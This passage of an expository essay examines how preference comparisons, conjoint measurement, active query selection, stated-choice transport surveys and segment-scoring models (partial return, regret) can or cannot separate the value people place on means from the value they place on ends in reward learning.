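We can also protect against features we haven't thought of by making them vary independently of the features on the list. Say the researcher shows P many pairs in which one road is ten minutes faster, and the faster road is two points more dangerous in half of them and two points safer in the other half. P takes the faster road 55% of the time in the first half and 86% in the second, about 70% overall. The program still doesn't account for danger, but it now estimates the weight P gives to each minute at 0.087, close to the true value of 0.1. Some error remains because the hidden feature makes P's answers look noisier than they are. Surveys of real travellers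 often vary features independently for this reason, and reward models trained without such variation can learn to reward features that merely accompany what people like.

None of this works if the researcher can't vary the hidden feature even by accident. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* warns that models built on hand-written lists of features can fail to capture what users prefer, and proposes learning the features from comparisons too. That helps with prediction, but the learned features aren't labeled as describing the drive or the result. Models that assume less also need more data. Biyik, Huynh and colleagues describe this trade-off for learning from demonstrations in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. Some methods assume that rewards are linear in a fixed list of features, while others assume less but need vastly more examples.

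### Every way with every result

The linear model assumes that the fortieth minute costs as much as the first, and that the step from danger 1 to danger 3 is as bad as the step from 3 to 5. We can drop both assumptions if we have enough roads. Take three levels of danger and three arrival times, and suppose we can find or simulate a road for every combination. P's scores would look like this:

| | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
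|---|---|---|---|
| Danger 1 | −2.4 | −3.4 (tunnel) | −4.4 (valley) |
| Danger 3 | −3.2 | −4.2 (main) | −5.2 |
| Danger 5 | −4.0 (cliff) | −5.0 | −6.0 |

The three original roads lie on a diagonal, so moving from one to another always changes both features. In the full grid, moving along a row changes only the result, and moving down a column changes only the way.

The theory of such grids is called additive conjoint measurement. The economist Gérard Debreu (1960), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, and the psychologist Duncan Luce with the statistician John Tukey, in 1964, arrived at it independently. They asked when a ranking of combinations comes from a sum

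score = m(way) + e(result)

where m and e can be any functions at all. Nobody has to supply numbers for danger in advance. The ways could just be "tunnel", "ordinary road" and "cliff".

The method resembles measuring a plank by laying copies of a short rod end to end, an analogy that Bouyssou and Pirlot work out in detail in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (multiple criteria decision making). The rod here is the step from danger 3 to danger 1. We ask P what arrival time on a road of danger 1 would be exactly as good as arriving after 30 minutes on a road of danger 3. P says 38 minutes. We then ask again, starting from 38 minutes at danger 3, and P says 46. P values the stretches from 30 to 38 and from 38 to 46 as much as the same reduction in danger, so they are equally long on P's scale. If another driver's second answer were 43, the five minutes from 38 to 43 would matter as much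 to that driver as the eight from 30 to 38.

If the ranking passes some conditions, this procedure determines m and e except that we may multiply both by the same positive number and add a separate constant to each. So P's choices determine how the step from the tunnel to the cliff road compares with a ten-minute delay, which is the separation we wanted. They don't determine how much of the tunnel's −3.4 belongs to the drive and how much to the arrival, since we could add 100 to every m and subtract 100 from every e without changing the ranking.

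Several of the conditions are technical. The driver has to rank all plans consistently, both features have to matter, and we must be able to adjust one feature finely enough to produce exact ties. The two more substantive conditions are independence and cancellation. *Independence* requires that if P prefers danger 1 to danger 3 when both roads take 20 minutes, P also prefers danger 1 when both take 40.

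The cancellation test combines choices that trade one feature against the other. Suppose P makes these two:

- danger 5 and 30 minutes over danger 3 and 40 minutes
- danger 3 and 20 minutes over danger 1 and 30 minutes

The first choice means that arriving in 30 minutes instead of 40 is worth the increase in danger from 3 to 5. The second means that arriving in 20 minutes instead of 30 is worth the increase from 1 to 3. Together they imply that P must choose danger 5 and 20 minutes over danger 1 and 40 minutes, which matches the values in the table, −4.0 against −4.4. If a driver reliably chose the other way, no pair of functions m and e, whatever their shapes, could explain it.

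The version of this test for exact ties is named after G. Thomsen. Debreu extended Thomsen's theorem on three families of parallel lines. In a plot of danger against time, two of the families are the lines of equal danger and the lines of equal time. The third is the driver's indifference curves. If the ranking comes from a sum, the axes can be stretched so that these curves become straight and parallel. When three or more features matter, independence for every group of features makes the test unnecessary.

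Ranking a small grid of combinations determines the values of the levels less precisely. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example with three levels of one feature and two of the other, in which the middle level could be worth 1 or 2 on a scale from 0 to 3 without changing the ranking. They also give a ranking of nine combinations that satisfies independence but can't be reproduced by adding a value for each feature. For any finite list of answers, linear programming (a standard method for solving systems of inequalities) can check whether such a sum fits.

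Choice frequencies make this easier, because under the Bradley-Terry model the researcher can use them to estimate the sizes of the gaps in value between plans. Nine plans have eight gaps measured from a reference plan. Four are needed to set the two steps in danger and the two in time, and the other four can be used to test whether a plan's value is the sum of its values for danger and time. If the four fit that sum, the researcher has both scales and some evidence that adding them is the right kind of model.

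Bouyssou and Pirlot note three problems with asking people for exact ties: judgements of indifference are less firm than preferences, many of the options are fictitious and hard to imagine, and an error in the first step carries over into all the later ones. Decision analysts seldom use the procedure in practice. Roads that can't exist are also a problem, because their theorems for finely adjustable features require the complete grid of combinations, and comparable results for grids with gaps are hard to get.

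### With a child aboard

The sum fails when the value of a way depends on the result. Suppose the van sometimes takes P's daughter to school instead of taking parcels to the warehouse, so the end feature is now what arrives. Each point of danger lowers the plan's value to P by 0.4 when the van carries parcels and by 1.2 when it carries the child.

When P chooses between a road of danger 1 and an equally quick road of danger 5, the safer road scores 1.6 higher with parcels, and P picks it 83% of the time. With the child, it scores 4.8 higher, and P picks it 99% of the time. If a plan's score were the sum of a score for its result and a score for its method, the two percentages would be equal, because both roads lead to the same result and its score would cancel. This is true of any model in which the chance of a choice depends only on the difference in score, so the test doesn't depend on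 the logistic formula.

This only works if the noise in P's answers stays the same, and P may answer more carefully when the child is aboard. To check, we can also ask about time. If P is only being more careful, minutes will also seem three times as important, and P will still accept a delay of 4 minutes per point of danger. If danger itself matters more, P will accept 12 minutes per point.

When there is an interaction, there is no single answer to how much of P's preference belongs to the means. We could say that the safer road is worth 1.6 as a way of travelling, plus 3.2 when the child is aboard. We could equally say that it is worth 4.8, minus 3.2 for parcels, or that it is worth 3.2, plus 1.6 for the child or minus 1.6 for parcels. All three descriptions fit every comparison, because the comparisons determine only the four scores relative to each other. How we divide those scores among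 means, end and combination is a matter of convention.

A researcher who has only a ranking may not notice that two features interact. If delivering the child is worth 5 more than delivering parcels before we count danger, P ranks the plans, from best to worst, as child on the safe road, parcels on the safe road, child on the dangerous road, parcels on the dangerous road. Simply adding 2 points for a safe road and 1 for the child gives the same order. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out more generally that multiplying positive numbers for the features gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. Whether two features interact can therefore depend on whether we look at the ranking or at how much better one plan is than another.

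Other interactions do reverse the order. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention diners who want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, and so have no preference between the wines that is independent of the dish. Similarly, the dispatcher who would sack a driver for arriving early after a reckless drive has no preference between arrival times that is independent of how the driver drove.

Many decision analysts reply that such failures come from badly chosen features. If we replaced "danger" with "expected injury to whoever is aboard", perhaps a single weight would work for both the parcels and the child. This may well be the better model, but expected injury describes what happens to the passengers, so the change fixes the sum by replacing a feature of the means with a feature of the ends.

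### Letting a program choose the pairs

With two features, a researcher can see that a tunnel would help, but a robot has far more possible plans. For some of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 candidate questions for each task, but a person will answer perhaps thirty. In *active* learning, the program picks each question based on the earlier answers.

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced a rule for choosing questions, known as volume removal. The program assigns a plausibility to every possible set of weights. After each answer, it multiplies each plausibility by the probability of that answer under those weights. It asks the question expected to remove the most total plausibility. Sadigh and colleagues proved a limit on how many questions the method needs, and in simulated driving it converged faster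 than methods that didn't choose questions actively.

Bıyık and colleagues showed with a short proof that the rule has a flaw. If both options are the same plan, every set of weights gives each answer a probability of one half, so any answer removes half of the total plausibility. That is the most that a question with two options can be expected to remove, but the program learns nothing from the answer because every set of weights loses the same share.

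The two drivers show a milder form of the same flaw. Suppose a program knows that the driver is either P or Q and assigns them equal probability. Comparing the tunnel with the main road can tell them apart, while comparing the cliff road with the main road can't. Volume removal still selects the cliff road comparison, because it is expected to remove 49.5% of the plausibility and the tunnel comparison is expected to remove 45.8%.

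Bıyık and colleagues recommend maximising *information gain*, which is the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's weights. This measure favors questions whose answer the program can't predict but the person can give confidently. For P and Q, comparing the cliff road with the main road scores zero. Comparing the tunnel with the main road scores 0.007 bits, where 1 bit would settle which driver it is. Comparing the tunnel with a road of danger 5 that also takes 30 minutes scores 0.020 bits, because a wider gap in danger separates the drivers better.

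In simulations of four tasks, choosing questions by information gain learned the weights faster than choosing them by volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues also tested the methods with people, using 15 questions from each. Fifteen people answered questions about driving and about tossing an object into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a task with a real robot arm. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the driving and tossing tasks they less often reported that they couldn't tell the options apart.

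Which questions are good also depends on what the program is for. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes a rule that aims to find the best behaviour instead of the weights. It selects pairs where a mistake about the weights would lead to much worse behaviour. When the tunnel is open, P and Q both prefer it to the other three roads. Mistaking one for the other wouldn't change which road is chosen, so the rule doesn't favour questions that distinguish them. This suits a program that only has to choose a road, but someone who wants to know how much the drivers mind danger needs a different rule.

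None of these rules finds a feature that is missing from the list. Bıyık and colleagues assume that the features are given, and if danger isn't among them, a program can't search for two roads that differ only in danger.

### Comparisons against demonstrations

We could also watch what the drivers do instead of asking them to compare plans. Larian and colleagues compare the two kinds of data in machine teaching, where a teacher who already knows the right weights selects examples for a learner. They prove that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible weights than unlimited demonstrations do.

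A demonstration shows that the best plan beats the other plans from the same starting point, but it doesn't rank the others. Suppose the tunnel is open and P, who never makes mistakes, always takes it. P's choice of the tunnel over the cliff road shows only that avoiding a point of danger is worth more than 2.5 minutes to P. It could be worth 3 minutes or 300. From comparisons, we also learn that P prefers the cliff road to the main road, so avoiding a point of danger is worth less than 5 minutes.

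Larian and colleagues' theorem assumes that the reward is linear in known features, that the answers contain no mistakes, and that at least one comparison gives the learner information that the demonstrations don't already imply. Without the last assumption, comparisons still can't do worse than demonstrations, but they might do no better. Assuming no mistakes helps the proof, but here error-free answers leave a range of 2.5 to 5 minutes, which includes both P, at 4, and Q, at 3⅓. On these four roads, the two drivers can be told apart only by how often they make mistakes.

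With few examples, however, demonstrations narrow down the possible weights more than comparisons do. Larian and colleagues drew up to 20 random demonstrations or comparisons in one small grid world and measured how much of the space of weights remained possible. A single demonstration left only a small part of that space, because it compares the best action with every alternative at each step. Comparisons started far behind and came close only at 15 to 20 examples. Demonstrations stayed ahead at every number of examples tested, although Larian and colleagues describe comparisons as overtaking them as the number grows.

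A program that learns from demonstrations in one setting can still get the balance between ends and means badly wrong. Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people teach a robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. In several cases, a program trained on five demonstrations gave so much weight to avoiding the block that the arm made no attempt to reach the goal when the block was closer. Participants preferred the results of a method that used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. But many of them had struggled to steer the arm, which put the five-demonstration method at a disadvantage.

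Random comparisons can miss the means feature that matters most. In another of Larian and colleagues' tests, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without touching lava, which carried by far the largest penalty. Two randomly chosen trips rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so most comparisons gave no information about it. Stopping the agent mid-trip worked better, because the stops tended to come just before the lava.

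Choosing the examples deliberately solved this. Larian and colleagues' algorithm first picks environments whose trips differ in complementary ways, then picks examples within them. For comparisons in the lava task, it needed seven or eight environments on average. The resulting weights led to almost no loss of reward in layouts the algorithm hadn't used, while weights learned from the same number of randomly chosen examples led to a clear loss. The algorithm could select so well because it had the right weights from the start, which a researcher trying to discover someone's preferences does not.

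## What have experiments on human choices managed to separate?

Transport economists have asked thousands of drivers to make choices like the dispatcher's. Before building a road, governments want to know how much people would pay for it to be faster or safer. The features of existing roads often vary together, as they do on the dispatcher's three roads, so researchers describe imaginary routes whose features vary independently and ask people to choose among them. Economists call this a *stated-choice survey*.

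### Twelve accidents or twenty

Rizzi and Ortúzar (2003), in *Road Safety Valuation under a Stated Choice Framework*, describe a survey of 342 drivers about Route 68, the 120-kilometre road between Santiago and Valparaíso in Chile. Each driver made nine choices between two versions of the road. One card offered these:

| | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 1 h 30 min | 2 h |
| Fatal accidents per year | 12 | 20 |
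| Toll | $7 | $5 |

The instructions specified the other details of the trip. Some drivers, for example, had to imagine returning to Santiago after 8 p.m. on a working day, driving their own car and paying the toll themselves. They also learned that the real road had 12 accidents in 1997 that killed someone in a car.

Rizzi and Ortúzar fitted a logistic model with one weight per feature, like the models of drivers P and Q. Each extra dollar of toll lowered a route's score by 0.37, each extra minute of travel by 0.039 and each extra fatal accident per year by 0.103. On this card, Route 1 loses 0.74 for its higher toll but gains 1.17 for the half hour saved and 0.82 for the eight accidents avoided. Its score is therefore 1.25 higher than the other route's, and the model predicts that 78% of drivers would choose it.

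The ratios of these weights imply that drivers would pay about 28 cents per trip, or accept a delay of 2.6 minutes, to have one fewer fatal accident a year on the road.

Rizzi and Ortúzar described risk as accidents per year, although what presumably matters to drivers is their chance of dying. A count seemed easier to judge, because many people in an earlier survey couldn't tell that a 1 in 100 chance is greater than a 1 in 200 chance. Drivers also hear about crashes on the news as counts.

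But the cards didn't include how many people use the road, which is needed to turn the number of accidents into a probability. A second survey, of 94 drivers, used nearly the same design for a stretch of Route 5, which has about three times as many fatal accidents. Route 5 also has more traffic and fewer deaths per accident, so removing one accident there lowers each driver's risk by only half as much as on Route 68. Yet the Route 5 drivers were willing to pay 34 cents to remove one accident, slightly more than the Route 68 drivers. These amounts come to $1.5 million per death avoided on Route 5 and $0.6 million on Route 68.

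Rizzi and Ortúzar take this as support for economic theory, which predicts that people pay more for the same reduction in risk when they start from a higher risk. A simpler explanation is that drivers responded to the number on the card. A model that gives an accident the same weight on both roads fits the answers practically as well as one that lets the weights differ. If the simpler explanation is right, the survey measured how much people dislike a road with a bad record, and the price per death calculated from it reflects traffic volumes more than drivers' preferences.

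### Eight thousand Europeans on a motorway

Schoeters, Large and colleagues (2022) tried to close this gap in *Economic valuation of preventing fatal and serious road injuries*. They note that Hensher and colleagues (2009) also worked out the probabilities afterwards, from assumed traffic volumes. In their own survey, they told people that 20 million vehicles a year used each route. The 8,002 participants, recruited in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands, each made eight choices between two 50-kilometre motorway trips. The trips differed in cost, travel time, drivers killed per year and drivers seriously injured per year.

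The average person would pay about 31 cents per trip to remove one death a year. Over twenty million trips, that adds up to €6.2 million, which economists call the value of a statistical life. By the same method, avoiding a serious injury was worth €950,000, and saving an hour of travel was worth €16.10.

In the survey behind these figures, only the lowest level of risk, one death a year, was realistic for such a road. Schoeters and colleagues set the other levels at 8, 15 and 22 deaths because real motorways differ too little in safety for anyone to trade it against time. They used earlier estimates to space the levels so that one step on each scale (€1.50, 8 minutes, 7 deaths or 45 serious injuries) should matter about equally.

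The fitted weights look suspiciously like that design. Steps in time, deaths and injuries mattered almost exactly equally, and each mattered about 40% more than a step in cost. The earlier estimates may have had the proportions right, or people who couldn't picture one death in 20 million trips may have simply noticed whether a route was one, two or three steps worse. Repeating the survey with deaths spaced 14 apart would help distinguish these explanations, because people who count steps would then seem to value a life half as much. Schoeters and colleagues recommend studying how sensitive the results are to the levels.

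Many people also didn't answer as the model assumes. One of the eight choices included a route that was plainly worse, and 5.6% picked it. Among the rest, a third decided by the same feature every time, most often travel time. Someone who always takes the safest route may care a great deal about safety, may refuse on principle to trade it for anything else, or may have stopped reading about the other features. When Schoeters and colleagues asked these people for their reasons, nearly half said they would stick to their choice however bad the other features became, and 15% said they were simplifying the task.

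Schoeters and colleagues excluded people whose answers didn't seem to involve trade-offs. Of the 5,527 who remained, a fifth still contradicted themselves at least once. Neither problem changed the averages much. For example, putting back the people who chose by a single feature raises the value of a statistical life from €6.19 million to €6.35 million. But an average trade-off doesn't describe people who refuse to make any.

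These surveys separated travel time from the risk of a crash, but they didn't separate the wish to avoid death or injury from dislike of a frightening drive. Schoeters and colleagues described the risk as one "you personally face to be hit by another driver", so that people wouldn't expect to reduce it by driving carefully. Both trips were on a motorway, and nothing on the cards made one road more frightening than the other. The answers are therefore about avoiding death or injury, which many people would count as an end. To measure dislike of the drive itself, a survey would need to include a road that is unpleasant but perfectly safe.

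### What people buy when they buy an hour

The price people put on saving time can reflect more than the result they want, because a faster trip means less time in the vehicle as well as an earlier arrival. Someone who pays €12 to save an hour may want the hour for something else, or may just hate being on the train.

The economic theory of time use did not at first account for whether people like or dislike the time they spend. *Transport and time use* (Jara-Diaz, 2020) traces the theory to Gary Becker, who treated time as a resource in 1965 and concluded that an hour is worth what a person could earn in it. In 1971, DeSerpa added the constraint that each activity takes some minimum amount of time. People choose to spend more than the minimum on *leisure* activities, but only the minimum on others, such as commuting.

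Suppose we could lower the minimum for a trip by an hour. The traveller gains a free hour and loses whatever the hour of travelling was worth as an experience. Let μ be the satisfaction from an extra free hour, λ the satisfaction from an extra euro, and ∂U/∂t the satisfaction from an extra hour of travel, which may be negative. The gain κ is then

κ = μ − ∂U/∂t

and dividing by λ converts it into money:

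κ/λ = μ/λ − (∂U/∂t)/λ

In words:

value of travel time saved = value of leisure − value of time assigned to travel

The first term on the right is the value of what an earlier arrival makes possible, and the second is the value of the time spent on the trip. Choices between trips reveal only the left-hand side, which is the difference between the two. For example, a traveller who values a free hour at €20 and enjoys the train at €8 an hour would pay 20 − 8 = €12 to save an hour. A traveller who has little to do at home might value a free hour at only €5 but find the train miserable, at −€7 an hour, and would also pay 5 − (−7) = €12.

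If the railway offers both passengers faster trains at various prices, they will choose each option equally often. But making the ride completely neutral, without shortening it, would leave the first €8 an hour worse off and the second €7 an hour better off. A railway deciding between faster trains and better seats therefore needs to know which kind of passenger it has.

### A second equation from a week of diaries

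The missing number is the value of leisure, and researchers estimate it from how people spend the rest of their time and money. Hössinger, Aschauer and colleagues (2019), in *A joint time-assignment and expenditure-allocation model*, assume that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the time and money people devote to each thing they choose freely, so that every further hour or euro adds less than the last. Under this assumption,

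value of leisure = (Θ/Φ) × (free money / free time)

Θ measures how much the person cares about free time, and Φ measures how much they care about what free money buys. "Free" means what is left after work and commitments such as rent and housework.

Someone with €300 and 30 hours left over each week has €10 for every free hour. If Θ is twice Φ, leisure is worth €20 an hour, as for the traveller who enjoys the train. If Θ is half of Φ, it is worth €5. In the model, people add working hours until the value of another hour of work equals the value of an hour of leisure. The value of an hour of work is the wage, plus or minus the value they place on the work itself. The model therefore uses how long people work, given their wages and commitments, to estimate the ratio of Θ to Φ.

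The data are hard to collect, since the same person has to report trips, activities and purchases. Hössinger and colleagues used week-long diaries that Austrian workers filled in during 2015. They estimated that leisure was worth €8.17 an hour on average, compared with a mean wage of €12.14. Subtracting the wage from the value of leisure gives about −€4, which is the model's estimate of the value to workers of an hour of work, apart from the pay.

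They then subtracted values of travel time saved, taken from a related study of the same workers. Time spent walking had a negative value for everyone. Time in a car or on a bicycle had a mostly negative value, while time on public transport had a mostly positive one, averaging €0.27 an hour. So the average Austrian worker is roughly indifferent to time on public transport itself, and would pay for a faster trip mainly to spend the time elsewhere.

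In *Decomposition of the value of travel time savings* (2019), Schmid, Molloy and colleagues combined week-long diaries from 355 workers in Zurich with 8,692 real choices between means of transport and 3,902 hypothetical ones. That paper gave preliminary estimates, and the final ones appeared in the same group's *The value of travel time savings and the value of leisure* (2021). The table gives medians in Swiss francs per hour. The last column subtracts the final value of an hour saved from the final value of leisure, 25.2. The result is only a rough guide, because the median of a difference needn't equal the difference of the medians.

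| Way of travelling | Hour saved, 2019 | Hour saved, 2021 | Leisure minus hour saved, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car (with motorbike in 2021) | 19.6 | 30.6 | −5.4 |
| Carpooling | 22.8 | 27.7 | −2.5 |
| Carsharing | 19.5 | 26.7 | −1.5 |
| Walking | 18.2 | 26.7 | −1.5 |
| Bicycle | 11.2 | 18.2 | 7.0 |
| Public transport | 8.7 | 14.8 | 10.4 |

The final results resemble the Austrian ones, with unpleasant car travel and pleasant public transport. In the preliminary results, however, the median value of time in a car was positive, at 4.4 francs an hour. The value of leisure hardly changed between the two sets of results, from 25.8 to 25.2, but the estimate from the trip choices rose by more than half, which made the value of time in a car negative.

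That fragility is inherent in the method, which calculates the value of the trip by subtracting one large, uncertain number from another. A moderate error in either can change the sign of the result. The value of leisure is very uncertain. Hössinger and colleagues list earlier estimates from this family of models that range from €0.12 to €123 an hour. Even without the two studies they consider least reliable, the estimates range from 0.57 to 2.48 times the wage.

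Some of the spread comes from poor data, but the assumptions matter too. Many employees can't choose their hours, so the hours they work are weak evidence of how they value leisure. Researchers also have to decide which activities count as free time. Schmid and colleagues counted outings, entertainment and time online as free, and sleep and personal care as committed. They say such choices are somewhat arbitrary and influence the results. If we moved ten hours of gardening from committed to free in the example above, the traveller would have €7.50 per free hour instead of €10, and we would have to estimate the preferences again.

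A reanalysis of the Austrian diaries gives a similar reason for caution. *Updating the Value of Travel Time* (Dekker, Batley and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later team estimated the time-use and travel models jointly instead of one after the other. The estimated value of time on public transport rose from €0.27 to €5.38 an hour. Both estimates are positive, but €0.27 amounts to indifference, while €5.38 is more than half the value that the first analysis gave to the same workers' leisure.

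### Trains against cars

One part of this separation doesn't need the diaries. A person's free hour is worth the same whether it comes from a shorter drive or a shorter train ride. When we subtract one value of time saved from the other, the value of leisure therefore cancels:

hour saved by car − hour saved by train = pleasantness of the train − pleasantness of the car

With the final Zurich medians for cars and public transport, the difference is 30.6 − 14.8, so an hour on public transport is nearly 16 francs better than an hour in a car, whatever leisure is worth. Trip choices can show how much someone prefers one way of travelling to another, but not whether the better one is enjoyable or only less bad. Similarly, driver P's choices couldn't show how much of the tunnel's score came from the drive.

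The cancellation requires the *same* person in both vehicles, and national surveys have often failed to arrange that. Dekker and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence for the British Department for Transport, describe the problem in the last national study, from 2014–15, in which researchers asked people only about the transport they mainly used. Among commuters, bus passengers valued time least, more likely because they had less money to spend on saving it than because the bus was the most comfortable way to get to work. The researchers controlled for income but didn't trust the controls to remove the problem.

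British guidance therefore uses one value of time for all means of transport on commuting and other non-work trips, and separate values only for business trips. Swedish researchers found the same order, with bus lowest and car highest, but concluded that income was not the main cause and recommended keeping the differences. Dekker and colleagues plot the Swedish figures and still see a clear relationship with income, so they suspect that the figures contain some of the same mixture.

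Their remedy is to ask every person about at least two means of transport. A recent Norwegian study did this and still couldn't separate the effect of the traveller from the effect of the vehicle for some groups. People may also find it hard to judge a trip they seldom make. Dekker and colleagues are less enthusiastic about diaries, which they say need a lot of data. They doubt that diaries would add much to a national study beyond what simpler surveys can show.

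This is sensible for a government, which mostly needs the comparison between means of transport. Testing whether people travel only to arrive also requires the value of leisure, and so far estimates of that value depend heavily on the model.

### Paying to decide

Transport researchers cannot price an arrival alone, because every arrival requires a trip. Researchers can price a result alone in a laboratory experiment where the result is money, because a participant can put a price on a 60% chance of winning a sum when nothing else happens before the payout.

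Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used this to study whether people value making a decision themselves, beyond any effect on what they earn. People with this preference would be like Sandbu's and Sen's choosers, who care how an outcome comes about.

In the first part of the experiment, one participant, the principal, could choose a project or leave the choice to another, the agent. Whoever chose also decided how much costly effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely. The principal had to state the lowest effort from the agent at which they would accept handing over the decision. At exactly that level, the principal should be indifferent between keeping control and giving it up. Each option amounts to a lottery with known prizes and chances.

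In the second part, the same principals priced these two lotteries with no decision attached to either. A principal who cared only about results would price them equally, having just treated them as equally good. But on average, the principals valued the lottery that had come with giving up control about 17% more. If a principal prices that lottery at 117 and the other at 100, the right to decide must have been worth 17, because the principal was indifferent between the two when the 100 came with that right.

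This is the cleanest separation of the three. The ends are listed explicitly as the prizes and their chances, the researchers measure the value of everything on that list separately, and what remains can't be a preference over those ends. The subtraction assumes that principals state their true minimum. Anyone who asks for a little extra out of a habit of haggling will appear to value control for its own sake.

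*Data for: The intrinsic value of decision rights* (Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter, 2023) describes a replication that closely matched the original findings for individuals. The experiment also included teams, which on average valued control as much as individuals did. But teams that reached decisions smoothly valued it much less, often almost not at all, while teams that argued valued it very highly.

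Even a clean remainder doesn't show why people want to decide for themselves. They might like having power over others, dislike others having power over them, or want to rely on themselves. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes experiments in France and Japan that varied the task to tell these motives apart. Participants in both countries valued control, and self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect. If drivers are like these participants, the driver whom the dispatcher orders onto the cliff road may resent having to depend on the dispatcher's judgement more than the order itself.

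## Is a route liked for itself or for where it is thought to lead?

The people who priced decision rights knew that nothing else would happen before the payout, but people who watch driving clips usually have to guess what comes next. A program that learns from their answers depends on an assumption about how those guesses affect the answers. If the assumption is wrong, the program can record a guess about the future as a preference for the road itself.

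### Three ways to score a clip

Take a segment that starts in state s₀, ends in state sₙ and earns the rewards r₀ to rₙ₋₁ on the way. Researchers mostly assume that people score it by one of these formulas:

partial return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁

regret = [V\*(s₀) − Q\*(s₀, a₀)] + … + [V\*(sₙ₋₁) − Q\*(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)]

bootstrapped return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V(sₙ)

V\*(s) is the highest total reward that can be expected from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the highest that can be expected after first taking action a. Each bracket is the expected reward lost through one decision, so a segment without mistakes has a regret of zero. *Cumulative advantage* is regret with the sign reversed. V, without the star, is the person's own estimate of the reward that will follow the final state, and it may be badly wrong.

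When chance plays no part, the intermediate values in the regret formula cancel:

regret = V\*(s₀) − [r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V\*(sₙ)]

Regret and bootstrapped return both include the rewards in the clip and the rewards expected after it ends. Regret also adjusts for how good the starting position was.

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the three scores with a robot on a grid. Its owner wants it to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows a step to the left. The other carries twice the penalty but brings the robot closer to the treasure, unless a robot that leaves the grid on the left reappears on the right.

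Suppose the robot is in the second cell of a row of eight and the treasure is in the eighth. The robot loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching the treasure. The first clip shows one step left, to the end of the row, and the second shows two steps right. If the edges are ordinary, the first clip ends seven steps from the treasure, in a cell worth 3 points, and the second ends four steps away, in a cell worth 6. If the row wraps around, the left end is one step from the treasure and worth 9, and the other cell is still worth 6.

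| Score | Ordinary edges: one step left | Ordinary edges: two steps right | Wrap-around: one step left | Wrap-around: two steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Regret (lower is better) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Bootstrapped return | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Partial return favors the step left whatever the viewer believes, because that clip is shorter. The other two scores favor whichever clip the viewer thinks has improved the robot's position.

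If the edges are ordinary but the viewer believes they wrap around, the viewer picks the step left 98% of the time, whether judging by regret or by bootstrapped return. A program that assumes partial return infers that the viewer likes moving left. On the correct map, moving left wastes two steps, so a program that has this map and assumes regret attributes the choice to a large reward at the left end. A program that assumes bootstrapped return can leave the rewards unchanged and infer that the viewer is optimistic about the left end.

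We could test which explanation is right by comparing two more clips, one where the robot waits at the left end for one step and one where it waits there for three. Both clips end in the same cell, so what the viewer expects to happen next affects both equally. Someone who only thinks of the left end as a shortcut scores the shorter wait −1 and the longer wait −3, and picks the shorter one 88% of the time. Someone who likes the left end enough to outweigh the penalty for waiting prefers the longer one.

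Recent work on learning from segments often assumes that people look ahead. *SP3O* (2026) uses a score between partial return and regret, because viewers can extrapolate from a segment to later states and actions. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a language model's unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue.

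### What answers based on regret reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that regret has an advantage over partial return. Suppose people choose by regret, and researchers collect unlimited answers about every pair of segments of a given length. Any reward function that fits all the answers then has the same optimal policies as the true one.

The proof uses only the order of the segments. Regret is zero for segments without mistakes and positive for all others, so the top-ranked segments are exactly those without mistakes. The actions in them are the best available in their states, and listing the best actions for every state gives the optimal policies.

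This helps someone who wants a well-driven van, but very different rewards can share the same optimal policies. For our question, comparisons based on regret can even be less informative than comparisons based on partial return. Potential shaping lowers V\*(s) and Q\*(s, a) by the same amount, so it leaves every bracket in the regret formula unchanged. If a dispatcher judges clips by adding up their rewards, the choice between a clip of the van driving onto the bridge and an empty clip can show whether the arrival reward or the bridge reward is right. A dispatcher who judges by regret sees no mistake in either clip and picks each half the time, under both reward functions.

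The advantage of regret appears when chance is involved. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, a person can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the safe action is better. Someone who ranks clips by partial return, without errors, gives the same ranking in both cases, with winning first, the safe action second and losing last. Someone who ranks by regret puts the gamble above the safe action when the prize is 11 and below it when the prize is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses.

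If people make Bradley-Terry errors, answers based on partial return can distinguish the two prizes in principle. But people would pick the safe clip over the winning one about once in 60,000 answers when the prize is 11 and about once in 8,000 when it is 9, so no realistic survey could detect the difference.

### What clips of equal length hide

Researchers usually ask people to compare clips of equal length, which hides some preferences that complete plans reveal. Suppose the dispatcher adds up rewards and compares ten-minute clips of the valley road and the cliff road. A penalty or bonus of 0.1 per minute shifts both scores by the same 1 point and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The dispatcher's answers therefore don't show whether they want the van to arrive sooner or later, even though arrival time is the only end feature on the list.

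Getting this wrong can reverse the task. As Knox and colleagues point out, if every step towards a goal loses 1 point, the best policy is to reach the goal quickly, but if every step earns 1 point, the best policy is never to reach it. Comparing complete trips of different lengths shows whether steps are penalised or rewarded. A penalty of 0.1 points per minute puts a 20-minute trip 2 points ahead of an equally safe 40-minute one, while a bonus of the same size puts it 2 points behind.

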